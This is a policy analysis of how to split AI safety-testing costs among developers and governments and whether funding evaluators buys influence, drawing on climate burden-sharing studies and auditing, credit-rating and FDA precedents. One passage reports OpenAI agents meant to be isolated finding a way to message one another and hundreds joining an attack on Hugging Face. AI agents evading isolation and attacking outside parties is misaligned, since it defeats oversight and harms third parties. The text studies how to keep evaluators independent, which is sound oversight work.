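The stand-alone test assumes that a developer that leaves will build the tests anyway, but it may not test at all. If A thinks the basic suite is worth $8 million to it and no law requires testing, it will refuse to pay $13.3 million under the layer rule or $10 million under compute shares. A voluntary scheme meant to include everyone must therefore pass the stand-alone test, but passing doesn't guarantee that everyone will join.

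A legal duty to pay changes B's choice. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that doesn't pay its assessment can't lawfully operate in the state, so it would still owe the assessment if it built its own tests. B would weigh $120 million against the sales it would lose by leaving the market, and with revenue of $60 billion it would almost certainly pay. If the law only required each developer to have its models tested somewhere, B could hire an outside tester for $100 million, and revenue shares would fail again.

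B could still complain that it was subsidising C. Young and colleagues argue that the threat to leave matters only when cooperation is voluntary, whereas the idea that everyone should cover at least the cost they add is a matter of fairness and applies even when the law compels them to join. The two conditions are mathematically equivalent when the bills cover the whole cost, so a scheme that fails one also fails the other.

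But a legislature that charges by ability to pay may want that subsidy. Income tax would fail the stand-alone test too, because rich taxpayers could often buy private versions of public services for less than they pay in tax. It seems reasonable to treat the test as a hard limit for a voluntary club and as one consideration among several for a law.

In practice, organisers don't always respect the limit, even when members can refuse to join. In the Swedish study, if costs were divided by population, the group around Malmö would have paid 34.2 million kronor for water it could have supplied itself for 20.8 million. A more remote group would have paid 10.1 million, although including it added 17.4 million to the cost. The municipalities still divided the cost of their joint water project by population. Young and colleagues weren't surprised, because the better methods need detailed estimates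 of costs that nobody has incurred, while population figures are easy to look up.

### Dividing the bill between governments and developers

An international scheme would probably need to decide how much governments and developers each pay in total before dividing either part. Existing schemes differ greatly on this. Denmark and Iceland provide weather and communication services to aircraft crossing the North Atlantic. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the agreements for these services have 25 member states and recover most of their costs from users. Transport Canada (2016) put the governments' part at 9.5 percent, divided by how many crossings each country's civil aircraft make. The split follows a principle, with governments paying the costs that the treaty text published by ICAO treats as not allocable to civil aviation.

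Companies that make flu vaccines, tests and drugs using the World Health Organization's flu surveillance network pay a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Governments set that total at half the network's running costs when they adopted the scheme in 2011. Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported that officials and industry were still discussing how to divide it among companies more than a year later.

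Suppose governments agree to pay part of the invented $200 million and divide that part according to the United Nations scale. The United States would pay 22 percent of the governments' part because the scale has a ceiling. Without the ceiling, it would pay about 25.3 percent. The developers would divide the rest of the $200 million by compute or by layers.

| Governments' part | C by compute, $ million | C by layers, $ million | United States with ceiling, $ million | United States without ceiling, $ million |
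|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 126 | 129 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 50 percent | 70 | 71.7 | 22 | 25.3 |
| 90 percent | 14 | 14.3 | 39.6 | 45.5 |

Switching between the two formulas never changes C's bill by more than $3 million, while raising the governments' share of the budget from 10 to 90 percent cuts it by more than $110 million. The American government's bill also depends far more on the governments' share than on the ceiling. If all three developers were American, the rest of the world would pay $15.6 million when governments cover 10 percent of the budget and $140.4 million when they cover 90 percent.

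For small payers such as A and poor countries, unlike large developers, the choice of formula can matter more than the split between companies and governments. At an even split, A pays $5 million by compute and $33.3 million under equal shares, while raising the governments' part from 10 to 90 percent saves it less than $11 million under the layer rule. Bangladesh would pay $10,000 on the UN scale at an even split, and $460,000 if governments paid by share of world income. On the UN scale, its bill rises only from $2,000 to $18,000 as the governments' part goes from 10 to 90 percent.

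Public money also makes the developers' choice of formula less contentious. If governments cover half the cost, equal shares come to $33.3 million each, and revenue shares come to $10 million, $60 million and $30 million. Both formulas now pass the stand-alone test. The subsidy has this effect only if it goes to the shared centre, because a subsidy that developers could take elsewhere would also make leaving cheaper.

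The Shapley value can't settle the governments' share, because the result depends on how many parties they count as. Suppose governments want every test for the sake of the public, so their stand-alone cost is $200 million, the same as C's. Counted as a single party, they pay $80 million, or 40 percent. Counted as 190 separate parties, they pay about 99 percent, and the three developers together pay less than $2 million. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either count. The stand-alone test doesn't help either, because the governments could pay anything from nothing to the full $200 million and still pass it. Negotiators have to settle the split by arguing about who is responsible, who benefits and who can afford it.

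### Disputed costs, uncertain risks and research

The layer rule depends on where accountants draw the lines between layers. Suppose $30 million of C's $100 million layer pays for a secure computer room. If C persuades the centre that the room protects everyone's secrets and belongs in the basic suite, A and B each pay $10 million more and C pays $20 million less. Engineers had similar trouble with the Swedish water system, where some pumping stations served both the regional network and the local one. Stand-alone costs are even easier to dispute, because they are estimates for projects that nobody has built. A developer that wants a smaller bill can claim that it could do the work very cheaply, and outsiders will struggle to disprove it.

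Testers can't know for certain which tests a model needs until they have run some of them. If they decide that B's next model needs the advanced tests as well, B's bill rises from $43.3 million to $93.3 million and C's falls by the same $50 million. That is a lot of money to depend on a judgement about a model's abilities, and both companies would probably hire experts to contest it. One remedy is to base each year's shares on the previous year's models. No developer's current bill would then depend on a test in progress, although the result would still affect next year's bill.

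Like any charge that only recovers costs, the layer rule's charge also does not depend on how much danger remains after testing, so C pays $143.3 million however well its safeguards work.

The Shapley value works least well for safety research. Suppose the three developers add $60 million to the budget for research on detecting deception in models. The research costs the same whether one company uses the results or all three do, so no part of the cost can be attributed to any one of them. The Shapley value then assigns each company $20 million, only because nothing in the costs distinguishes one company from another. Any division of the research budget, considered separately from the other costs, passes the stand-alone test, because no group could do the work for less than $60 million.

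The layer rule can't help set the size of the research budget either, because it starts from a list of tests that each model needs, and research has no such list. If companies are asked what the research is worth to them, they have the same reason to understate it as they do under Lindahl's prices. In Young's book, the economist Theodore Groves proves that no method of charging exactly the full cost of a shared service like this can reliably prevent such understatement.

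## Which rules people and negotiators accept as fair

A formula for dividing costs is only useful if the parties accept it. Climate negotiators have argued about how to share costs since the early 1990s, so most of the evidence on what people accept comes from climate policy. It covers both which rules people call fair and when they actually pay, which can differ because people can call a rule fair without paying anything.

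People disagree about fairness even when they have no country or company to defend. In 2007 the economist Alexander Cappelen and three colleagues published an experiment with 96 Norwegian students. Each student chose how much money to invest, and chance gave some a high rate of return and others a low one. The researchers then put the students in pairs and asked each how to divide the pair's total earnings. They estimated that about 44 percent considered an equal split fair in every case, 38 percent thought the division should reflect how much each student had invested but not their luck, and 18 percent thought each student should keep what they had earned.

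Students also tended to take more than they thought fair. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a student chooses y, the amount to keep, so as to maximise

V = y − b(y − m)²/2

where m is the amount she considers fair and b is how much she dislikes departing from it. Her best choice is y = m + 1/b, so she takes a little extra however clear her idea of fairness is. The same could happen with costs. Suppose six developers all agreed that $14 million each was a fair way to split CAISI's $84 million. If each then offered $2 million less than that, the centre would be $12 million short.

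### Negotiators and the cheapest principle

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, tested whether parties to the climate talks choose rules that save them money. They used a model of energy markets to estimate what four rules would cost each major party in 2020. In 2004, they also contacted about 1,500 people involved in climate policy to ask how strongly each party would support each rule, and about 230 took part.

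The polluter-pays rule divides costs in proportion to each party's current emissions, and the ability-to-pay rule divides them in proportion to national income. The other two rules divide the right to emit. One cuts everyone's emissions by the same percentage, and the other gives every person in the world an equal allowance.

| Respondents who expected strong support, in percent | European Union | Developing countries and China | United States |
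|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 78.2 | 61.0 | 41.0 |
| Ability to pay | 55.7 | 65.5 | 29.8 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 50.9 | 29.1 | 60.8 |
| Equal emissions per person | 40.1 | 59.5 | 35.7 |

The table lists the rules from cheapest to most expensive for the European Union, and expected EU support falls as the cost rises. A statistical analysis found that the more a rule would cost the EU, Russia or the United States, the less support respondents expected from that party. It found no clear link for the developing countries, perhaps because their interests vary.

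The American figures fit that summary less well. In the model's estimates, ability to pay was the cheapest rule for the United States, yet respondents expected the United States to support it least. Those estimates relied on forecasts of fast growth in poorer countries. Respondents may have been thinking of incomes at the time, under which the rule would have cost the United States much more. The survey also recorded which rules respondents expected each party to support, not the parties' stated positions. Only about ten respondents lived in the United States and two in Russia.

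Respondents were more likely to see self-interest in other parties' positions than in their own. Among Europeans, 97 percent said it played an important role in the position of the developing countries and China, compared with 75 percent of respondents from those countries. Among respondents from the developing countries and China, 71 percent said the same of the European Union's position, compared with 52 percent of Europeans.

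Respondents to the same questionnaire said which rules they personally preferred. *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (Lange, Vogt and Ziegler, 2006) found that the polluter-pays rule was among the most widely accepted, but that people from richer countries liked both it and the ability-to-pay rule less than others did. People from richer countries were more favourable to equal emissions per person in the long run, even though this went against their self-interest.

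Negotiators may find it easier to accept a mixture of rules than a single rule. *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties* (Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler, 2014) analysed answers from 329 people involved in the climate talks. Each person divided 100 points among seven rules and a space for suggesting others. Fewer than 3 percent gave all their points to one rule, and more than 80 percent gave some to at least half the rules. On average, 19.3 points went to polluter pays based on current emissions, 18.8 to polluter pays based on emissions since 1990, 14.0 to ability to pay, and more than 10 to each of the other rules.

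The survey's design probably encouraged this. People dividing points among several options tend to give some to each, and an even split among the seven rules would have given each about 14 points. The results are decent evidence that negotiators can accept a mixture of rules, but weak evidence for any particular weights. The respondents also disagreed about how much to cut global emissions. On average, Europeans wanted a 60 percent cut by 2050, while those from Brazil, South Africa and China wanted 10 percent.

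When a treaty needs everyone's consent, a rule that few people oppose may be more useful than one that many strongly support. Kesternich and colleagues describe a survey of 500 participants at the 2009 Copenhagen summit in which ability to pay looked most promising by that standard.

### What citizens prefer

Ordinary people also favour rules that help their own country. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009. Respondents chose between pairs of plans for cutting world emissions by 60 percent. The plans differed in which of four rules countries would use to share the cost and in how much the respondent's household would pay. From these choices, the researchers estimated how many extra dollars a year a household would pay to have each rule instead of the average of all four.

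| Rule for sharing the cost | Share paid by countries like the US, percent | Share paid by countries like China, percent | Value to an American household, $ | Value to a Chinese household, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical emissions | 67 | 18 | −9.10 | 141.37 |
| Equal emissions per person | 55 | 38 | −22.20 | −77.53 |
| Ability to pay | 47 | 29 | 9.40 | 90.26 |
| Current emissions | 42 | 40 | 21.90 | −154.11 |

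Chinese respondents ranked the four rules from least to most costly for China. Americans also ranked them by cost to their own country, except that they preferred historical emissions to equal emissions per person. Ability to pay came second in both countries, which Carlsson and colleagues saw as a faint hope for compromise.

More education didn't make people more impartial. Americans with a university degree valued the current-emissions rule, the cheapest for their country, at $34.30 a year, while other Americans valued it at $16.30. The difference in how much households valued the best and worst rules was about $295 for Chinese households and $44 for American ones. Chinese households may have cared much more about fairness, or they may have doubted that anyone would collect the money.

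*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) reports a conjoint survey in which about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compared pairs of climate treaties that varied in several features at once. Support fell as household costs rose, and it was higher when the treaty divided costs by a familiar principle of fairness, included more countries and had a small penalty for missing targets. In the United States, changes in treaty design raised support from 29 to 47 percent.

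Both surveys treated the household's cost and the sharing rule as separate features, so a respondent could choose both a rule that was expensive for her country and a low bill for herself. Anderson, Bernauer and Balietti (2017) argue in *Effects of fairness principles on willingness to pay for climate change mitigation* that such surveys show which principles people will accept, but not what they would pay once a principle determined their own bill.

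Self-interest doesn't fully explain which rules people accept as fair. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, argue that support for climate policy depends partly on what emission cuts would cost a person's industry and partly on the social norms that person has absorbed. According to Kesternich and colleagues, a survey of 400 Swedes found that they preferred equal emissions per person even though it would cost them more. Replacing the names of countries with anonymous labels made no significant difference to their answers.

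### Hiding who pays

Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, tested whether different cultural ideas of fairness might lead Americans and Chinese to disagree. They had 332 American and 292 Chinese students use a slider to divide the cost of a shared environmental problem between a rich, slow-growing country and a poorer, fast-growing one.

When students knew which countries were involved and that the problem was climate change, the Americans thought China should bear 41.7 percent of the cost and the Chinese said 26.3 percent. Other students saw the same incomes and growth rates, but the countries were called "Country A" and "Country B" and had to build a dam. In that version, the Americans assigned 33.9 percent of the cost to the poorer country and the Chinese assigned it 33.6 percent. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in a third version,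 about two farmers and a stream.

The disagreement therefore came from knowing who would pay. However, the students saw figures for income and growth but none for past emissions, the subject that most divides the two governments. They agreed on how much a richer party should pay, but might still have disagreed about how much a party more responsible for past emissions should pay.

*Citizens’ perceptions of fairness in international climate policy* (2014) surveyed people in China, Germany and the United States and found that all three groups ranked the main fairness principles in the same order, with responsibility for emissions first. The survey didn't tell respondents what each principle would cost them or their country, so this agreement may not hold when people know the costs.

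In *What Is Fair?*, Brick and Visser (2015) had players from the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Africa choose a rule for sharing the cost of cutting emissions, with real money at stake. In one version, each player represented their own country. In the other, players chose a rule before learning which country they represented. The differences between the two versions suggested that American and Chinese players had used polluter-pays rules to suit their countries' interests.

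### When people actually pay

People can favor a cost-sharing rule in a survey and still not pay what it requires. Anderson and colleagues had 414 people play an online bargaining game in which two players had to cover a cost of 30 units, worth 60 cents. One player proposed how much she would pay, and the other accepted or refused. If he refused, a simulated climate disaster could follow. The players differed in wealth and in how much they had contributed to the risk of disaster.

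Proposers wanted their partner to pay more if the partner was rich or had added more to the risk. But they didn't offer significantly more when they themselves were rich or responsible, unless they were unusually altruistic. Responders did accept larger bills when they were rich or had added more to the risk. This suggests that the party drafting a cost-sharing proposal will apply these standards mainly to the other parties.

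The experiment can't show which principle the players cared about, wealth or responsibility, because the two rose together so closely that the researchers had to analyse them separately. With AI, dividing costs by wealth would often charge different parties than dividing them by responsibility.

An earlier game by Robert Gampfer, published in 2014, gave a more hopeful result. His students proposed to pay more when they were richer or had contributed more to the problem. But proposers demanded better terms for themselves when the other player was more vulnerable to the disaster, and the vulnerable players still refused many offers that seemed unfair. Countries that depend on foreign AI could face the same choice between a bad deal and no protection.

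Larger groups have trouble even when everybody starts out equal. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues studied 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the students kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

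A student who paid an equal share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. One who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average in the 90 percent version, €20 in the 50 percent version and €36 in the 10 percent version. Five of the ten groups in the 90 percent version reached the target, compared with one in the 50 percent version and none in the 10 percent version. The sharing rule was obvious and nobody had a reason to dispute it, but that wasn't enough to get groups to raise the money when the danger seemed modest. A developer that puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, and can't lose more than it is worth, has even less reason to pay voluntarily.

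In 2011, Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added inequality to the version with a 50 percent chance of loss. In some groups, the computer made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds and let the other three pay nothing. If everyone then paid €2 a round, the group would reach €120, but the first three players would have paid €26 each and the others €14. To even out the totals, those who had paid nothing would each have to contribute €20 over the last seven rounds, and the others €8.

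Two of the ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of the ten in which the computer had made everyone pay the same at first. When players could announce non-binding pledges, six unequal groups and seven equal ones succeeded. Successful groups tended to even out the players' total payments, with the richer players paying more from early on. All the players had started with €40, and the richer ones had more left only because they hadn't paid yet. They may therefore have paid more because they felt they were catching up on what they owed, rather than because they could afford more.

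In the experiment reported in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, groups voted on how much each member should contribute. The vote had to be unanimous but wasn't binding. Groups that agreed usually paid what they had promised, while groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that never voted. Most groups chose contributions that cost each member the same, even though they could have earned more in total if the members with the lowest costs had contributed more. A pooled fund for AI safety could avoid this loss by collecting money from every developer and hiring whoever builds tests most cheaply.

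These games show that a specific, agreed list of payments helps and that people often want to equalise the burden, but not that polluter pays, the favourite in several surveys, raises more money than other rules. Enforcement may matter more than the choice of rule. In a 2013 experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl, groups that couldn't punish members drifted towards paying nothing, whether or not their members were alike. When members could fine one another, contributions rose, and members used the fines to enforce ideas about fair contributions rather than to equalise final earnings.

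### Polls about AI

There is no comparable evidence for AI. Polls usually ask whether governments should regulate AI and who should test it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development, and 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems. Neither question was about who should pay the experts. No prominent poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to divide the cost between companies and taxpayers, among companies or among countries.

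A survey that only asked whether AI companies should pay for testing wouldn't reveal much. A large majority would probably say yes, since most respondents don't own an AI company and may not expect the cost to reach them through higher prices. A better survey would copy the climate studies but make each respondent's cost depend on the rule for who pays. It could tell some respondents that taxpayers would cover CAISI's full budget at about 25 cents per American, and others that developers would pay and pass the cost on. It could also name the companies in one version and call them A, B and C in another.

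### From climate to AI

Responsibility is harder to measure in AI than in climate policy, where governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and this leaves more room for self-serving arguments. Kriss and colleagues recount an experiment by Eddy van Avermaet in which people filled out questionnaires and then divided a payment with another person. Those who had worked longer and completed more questionnaires kept about two-thirds of the money, while those who had done less on both counts split it equally. When one person had worked longer and the other had completed more, people in either position chose the measure that favoured them and kept more than half.

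Each of the three invented developers in the worked example could likewise defend on principle the rule under which it pays least. A pays least under compute shares, B under the layer rule and C under revenue shares. In the climate survey, ability to pay was the second choice of both Americans and Chinese, but these developers have no common second choice. A's is the layer rule, B's is compute shares and C's is equal shares.

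Mixing the formulas might help, as it seems to with climate negotiators. If half the bill were split by revenue and half by compute, A would pay $15 million, B $85 million and C $100 million. None of the three would get its best or worst result. But this split only just passes the stand-alone test, and would fail if B earned slightly more.

There are only a few frontier developers, roughly as many as the players in a laboratory group. That should make it easier to notice who hasn't paid and to agree on a list of payments. But the players in those games gained nothing when another player lost money. An AI company may be pleased if safety costs slow a competitor, and the American and Chinese governments may feel the same way about each other's companies. Such rivals would probably find each other's pledges less believable, so the success of pledges in the laboratory is a poor guide to what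 they would achieve in AI.

These studies also did not put companies and governments in the same negotiation. The players and survey respondents spoke for themselves or for countries. Even when they think their share of the cost is fair, chief executives have to justify it to investors and ministers have to get it through parliament, so both may offer less than they privately consider fair.

AI does have one advantage over climate policy. Countries have known for decades which of them emitted the most, but AI companies can't be sure where they will stand a few years from now. They could agree today on a formula that takes effect in three years and uses each company's compute and revenue at that time. This would hide some of what each company stands to gain or lose, much as the labels "Country A" and "Country B" did for the students. It would work less well on Alphabet, which can be fairly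 confident of still having large revenues.

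## Whether paying for an evaluation buys influence over it

A developer that helps pay for an evaluation may expect something in return. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier developers should pay for outside checks because they create the risks and profit from the products. It also warns that evaluators who need repeat business have a reason to please the companies that hire them. If both points are right, the companies with the clearest duty to pay are also the ones whose money is most likely to distort the results.

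Whether a company pays for an evaluation doesn't determine whether it controls it. A drug maker pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) millions of dollars to review a new drug, but it can't choose a more lenient regulator. OpenAI paid METR nothing to investigate a hack by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, but it invited METR, set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report.

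A client that chooses its own evaluator gives the evaluator a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator that honestly reports bad results has a probability d of losing the client, whose future business is worth B. If the evaluator instead gives a false pass, re-checks would expose it with probability q, costing the evaluator L in penalties and lost reputation. Leniency is profitable when dB > qL. If B is $4 million, d is 50 percent and L is $10 million, leniency is profitable unless re-checks catch at least 20 percent of false passes. If somebody other than the client assigns the work, d falls to zero and the gain from leniency disappears, even if the client still pays for the evaluation.

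### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required the more polluting plants there to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The state licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

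In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year randomised trial of a different system, run with the regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

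Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Re-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit, and the new system cut these false passes by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest people.

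The plants' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They had good reason to, since the regulator could close a plant with very high readings. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't compare a pool funded by the plants with one funded by taxpayers. It does show that a system can remain badly corrupted even when auditors are licensed and rotated every few years, which is a warning for any state that plans to license AI evaluators and let developers choose among them.

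Re-checking is harder in AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but a second team may get a different result from an AI model because it used better tools, not because the first team lied. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a partial solution from forensic science, which is to mix simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work. For example, an overseer could plant a backdoor in a model, send the model to the evaluators, and see whether they report the backdoor.

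### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors bought the ratings. Photocopiers made it easy to share them without paying, which was probably one reason the agencies began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds.

Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings a few years before Standard & Poor's did. In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to rate generously was greatest. It is hard to explain this pattern without the change in who paid, although the study wasn't a randomised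 trial.

Kalkar and colleagues recount that by the 2000s, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 percent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities later lost the rating. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, so payment can't be the only cause.

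The US Senate voted in 2010 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign a credit rating agency to each new structured security. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. The SEC reported in 2012, and issuers still choose their rating agencies.

### Fees for drug reviews

Drug makers have paid for FDA reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In the algebra above, d is zero, because a rejected company has no other US regulator to apply to.

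The fees helped make the FDA's reviews much faster. In 2020 Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported that reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one year in 2017. The money paid for more reviewers, but it came with deadlines that the agency negotiates with the industry every five years. Critics see these talks as a form of capture because the companies help set the terms on which the FDA judges them.

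The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to cause safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but a further study by Carpenter's team in 2012 found a similar pattern. The overall change in safety looks small. Congress's audit office found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after.

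Defenders of the fees reply that slow reviews also kill people. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn. AIDS patients had wanted faster approval as well as drug companies, and protested outside the agency in 1988. It is less obvious that the public gains much from getting an AI model a month earlier.

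Fees also influenced the FDA more subtly, through restrictions on how it could spend them. The original user-fee law let the agency spend the money on reviewing applications but not on monitoring side effects after approval. Congress did not loosen this restriction until 2002, and loosened it further in 2007. A fee for AI evaluations could leave the same gap if it funded only tests before release.

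### The overseer of company auditors

Listed companies hire accountants to check their books, and the accountants face much the same temptation as the Gujarat auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee based largely on their market value. The SEC approves its budget, about $400 million in 2025, and appoints its five members, of whom only two may be accountants.

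Companies still choose their auditors and pay them separately from the fee, although a committee of outside directors now makes the choice and the law bars auditors from selling many other services to their clients. Even so, inspections seem to help. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. The PCAOB could inspect some of these auditors but not others, whose governments refused access. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to report serious problems at their clients.

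PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they look for risky ones. In the board's worst scandal, the accounting firm KPMG hired several of the board's employees and got confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019. The scandal had nothing to do with the board's fee, so a fee-funded AI overseer would need rules about its staff's next jobs as well as its income.

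### How AI developers deal with evaluators now

Developers usually invite or hire the outsiders who evaluate their AI models, according to Kalkar and colleagues. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Developers can also limit what evaluators see and for how long.

The question of influence also arises when the evaluator is unpaid, as in the investigation of the July hack. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent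 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the investigation relied on a model from the same family as some of the attackers.

The credits are worth more than CAISI spends on a technical employee in a year, but only about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. METR could perhaps have raised the money elsewhere, but no donor could have given it the thousand-odd private transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

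OpenAI also set the scope, which left out earlier incidents in training and the company's plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. METR nevertheless stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had complained about.

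An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with developers and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

METR has strict rules about accepting cash. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from the British AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a different view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. That position is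 also reasonable, since a field that depends on donations can do only as much testing as donors will fund.

Donors may also influence evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the best-known evaluators grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, much of it aimed at extinction risks, and that their staff and board members often overlap. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such shared views determine which dangers get attention. This is a real concern, but it differs from the problem with credit ratings. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe has little reason to want a lenient report on that risk, but may not care much about biased hiring software.

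Personal ties could make an evaluator more lenient. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant that close to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

That criticism came after Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work under these terms and would publish its results. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially.

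OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce is staying for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

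The terms on publication are better than the short visits suggest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz is less impressed by the arrangement with Goodfire, which he thinks looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

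Under these promises, developers still decide whom to invite and for how long. The main proposals for changing that differ in which powers they would take away from developers.

| | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | METR's donors, with credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Developers | A fund administrator | Rules that require a public statement |
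| Industry-funded regulator | Developers or their suppliers | The regulator | Largely undecided |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The government | Officials |

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers still pay for evaluations but no longer choose the evaluator. An oversight body would license evaluators as IVOs and review their work. Within that body, a separately governed fund administrator would collect the developers' payments and hire the IVOs. Neither developers nor IVOs would help run the fund.

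Suppose developer C from the worked example wants to release a new model. The law would make C pay for the evaluation in advance, on a sliding scale based on C's size and the complexity of the evaluation. A public body would approve the fees, and C couldn't withhold payment over a finding it disliked.

Qualified IVOs would then bid by submitting plans that set out the question, the methods and the access they needed. A committee with fixed terms would rule out bids with insufficient expertise or security before comparing prices. Where several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. C could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't ask for a different one in the hope of a more lenient evaluation.

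If C refused to hand over some evidence, an arbitrator would decide whether the IVO needed it. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so C couldn't pass by withholding evidence. The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO completed its plan, and would never see the findings. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a pass or for finding more faults.

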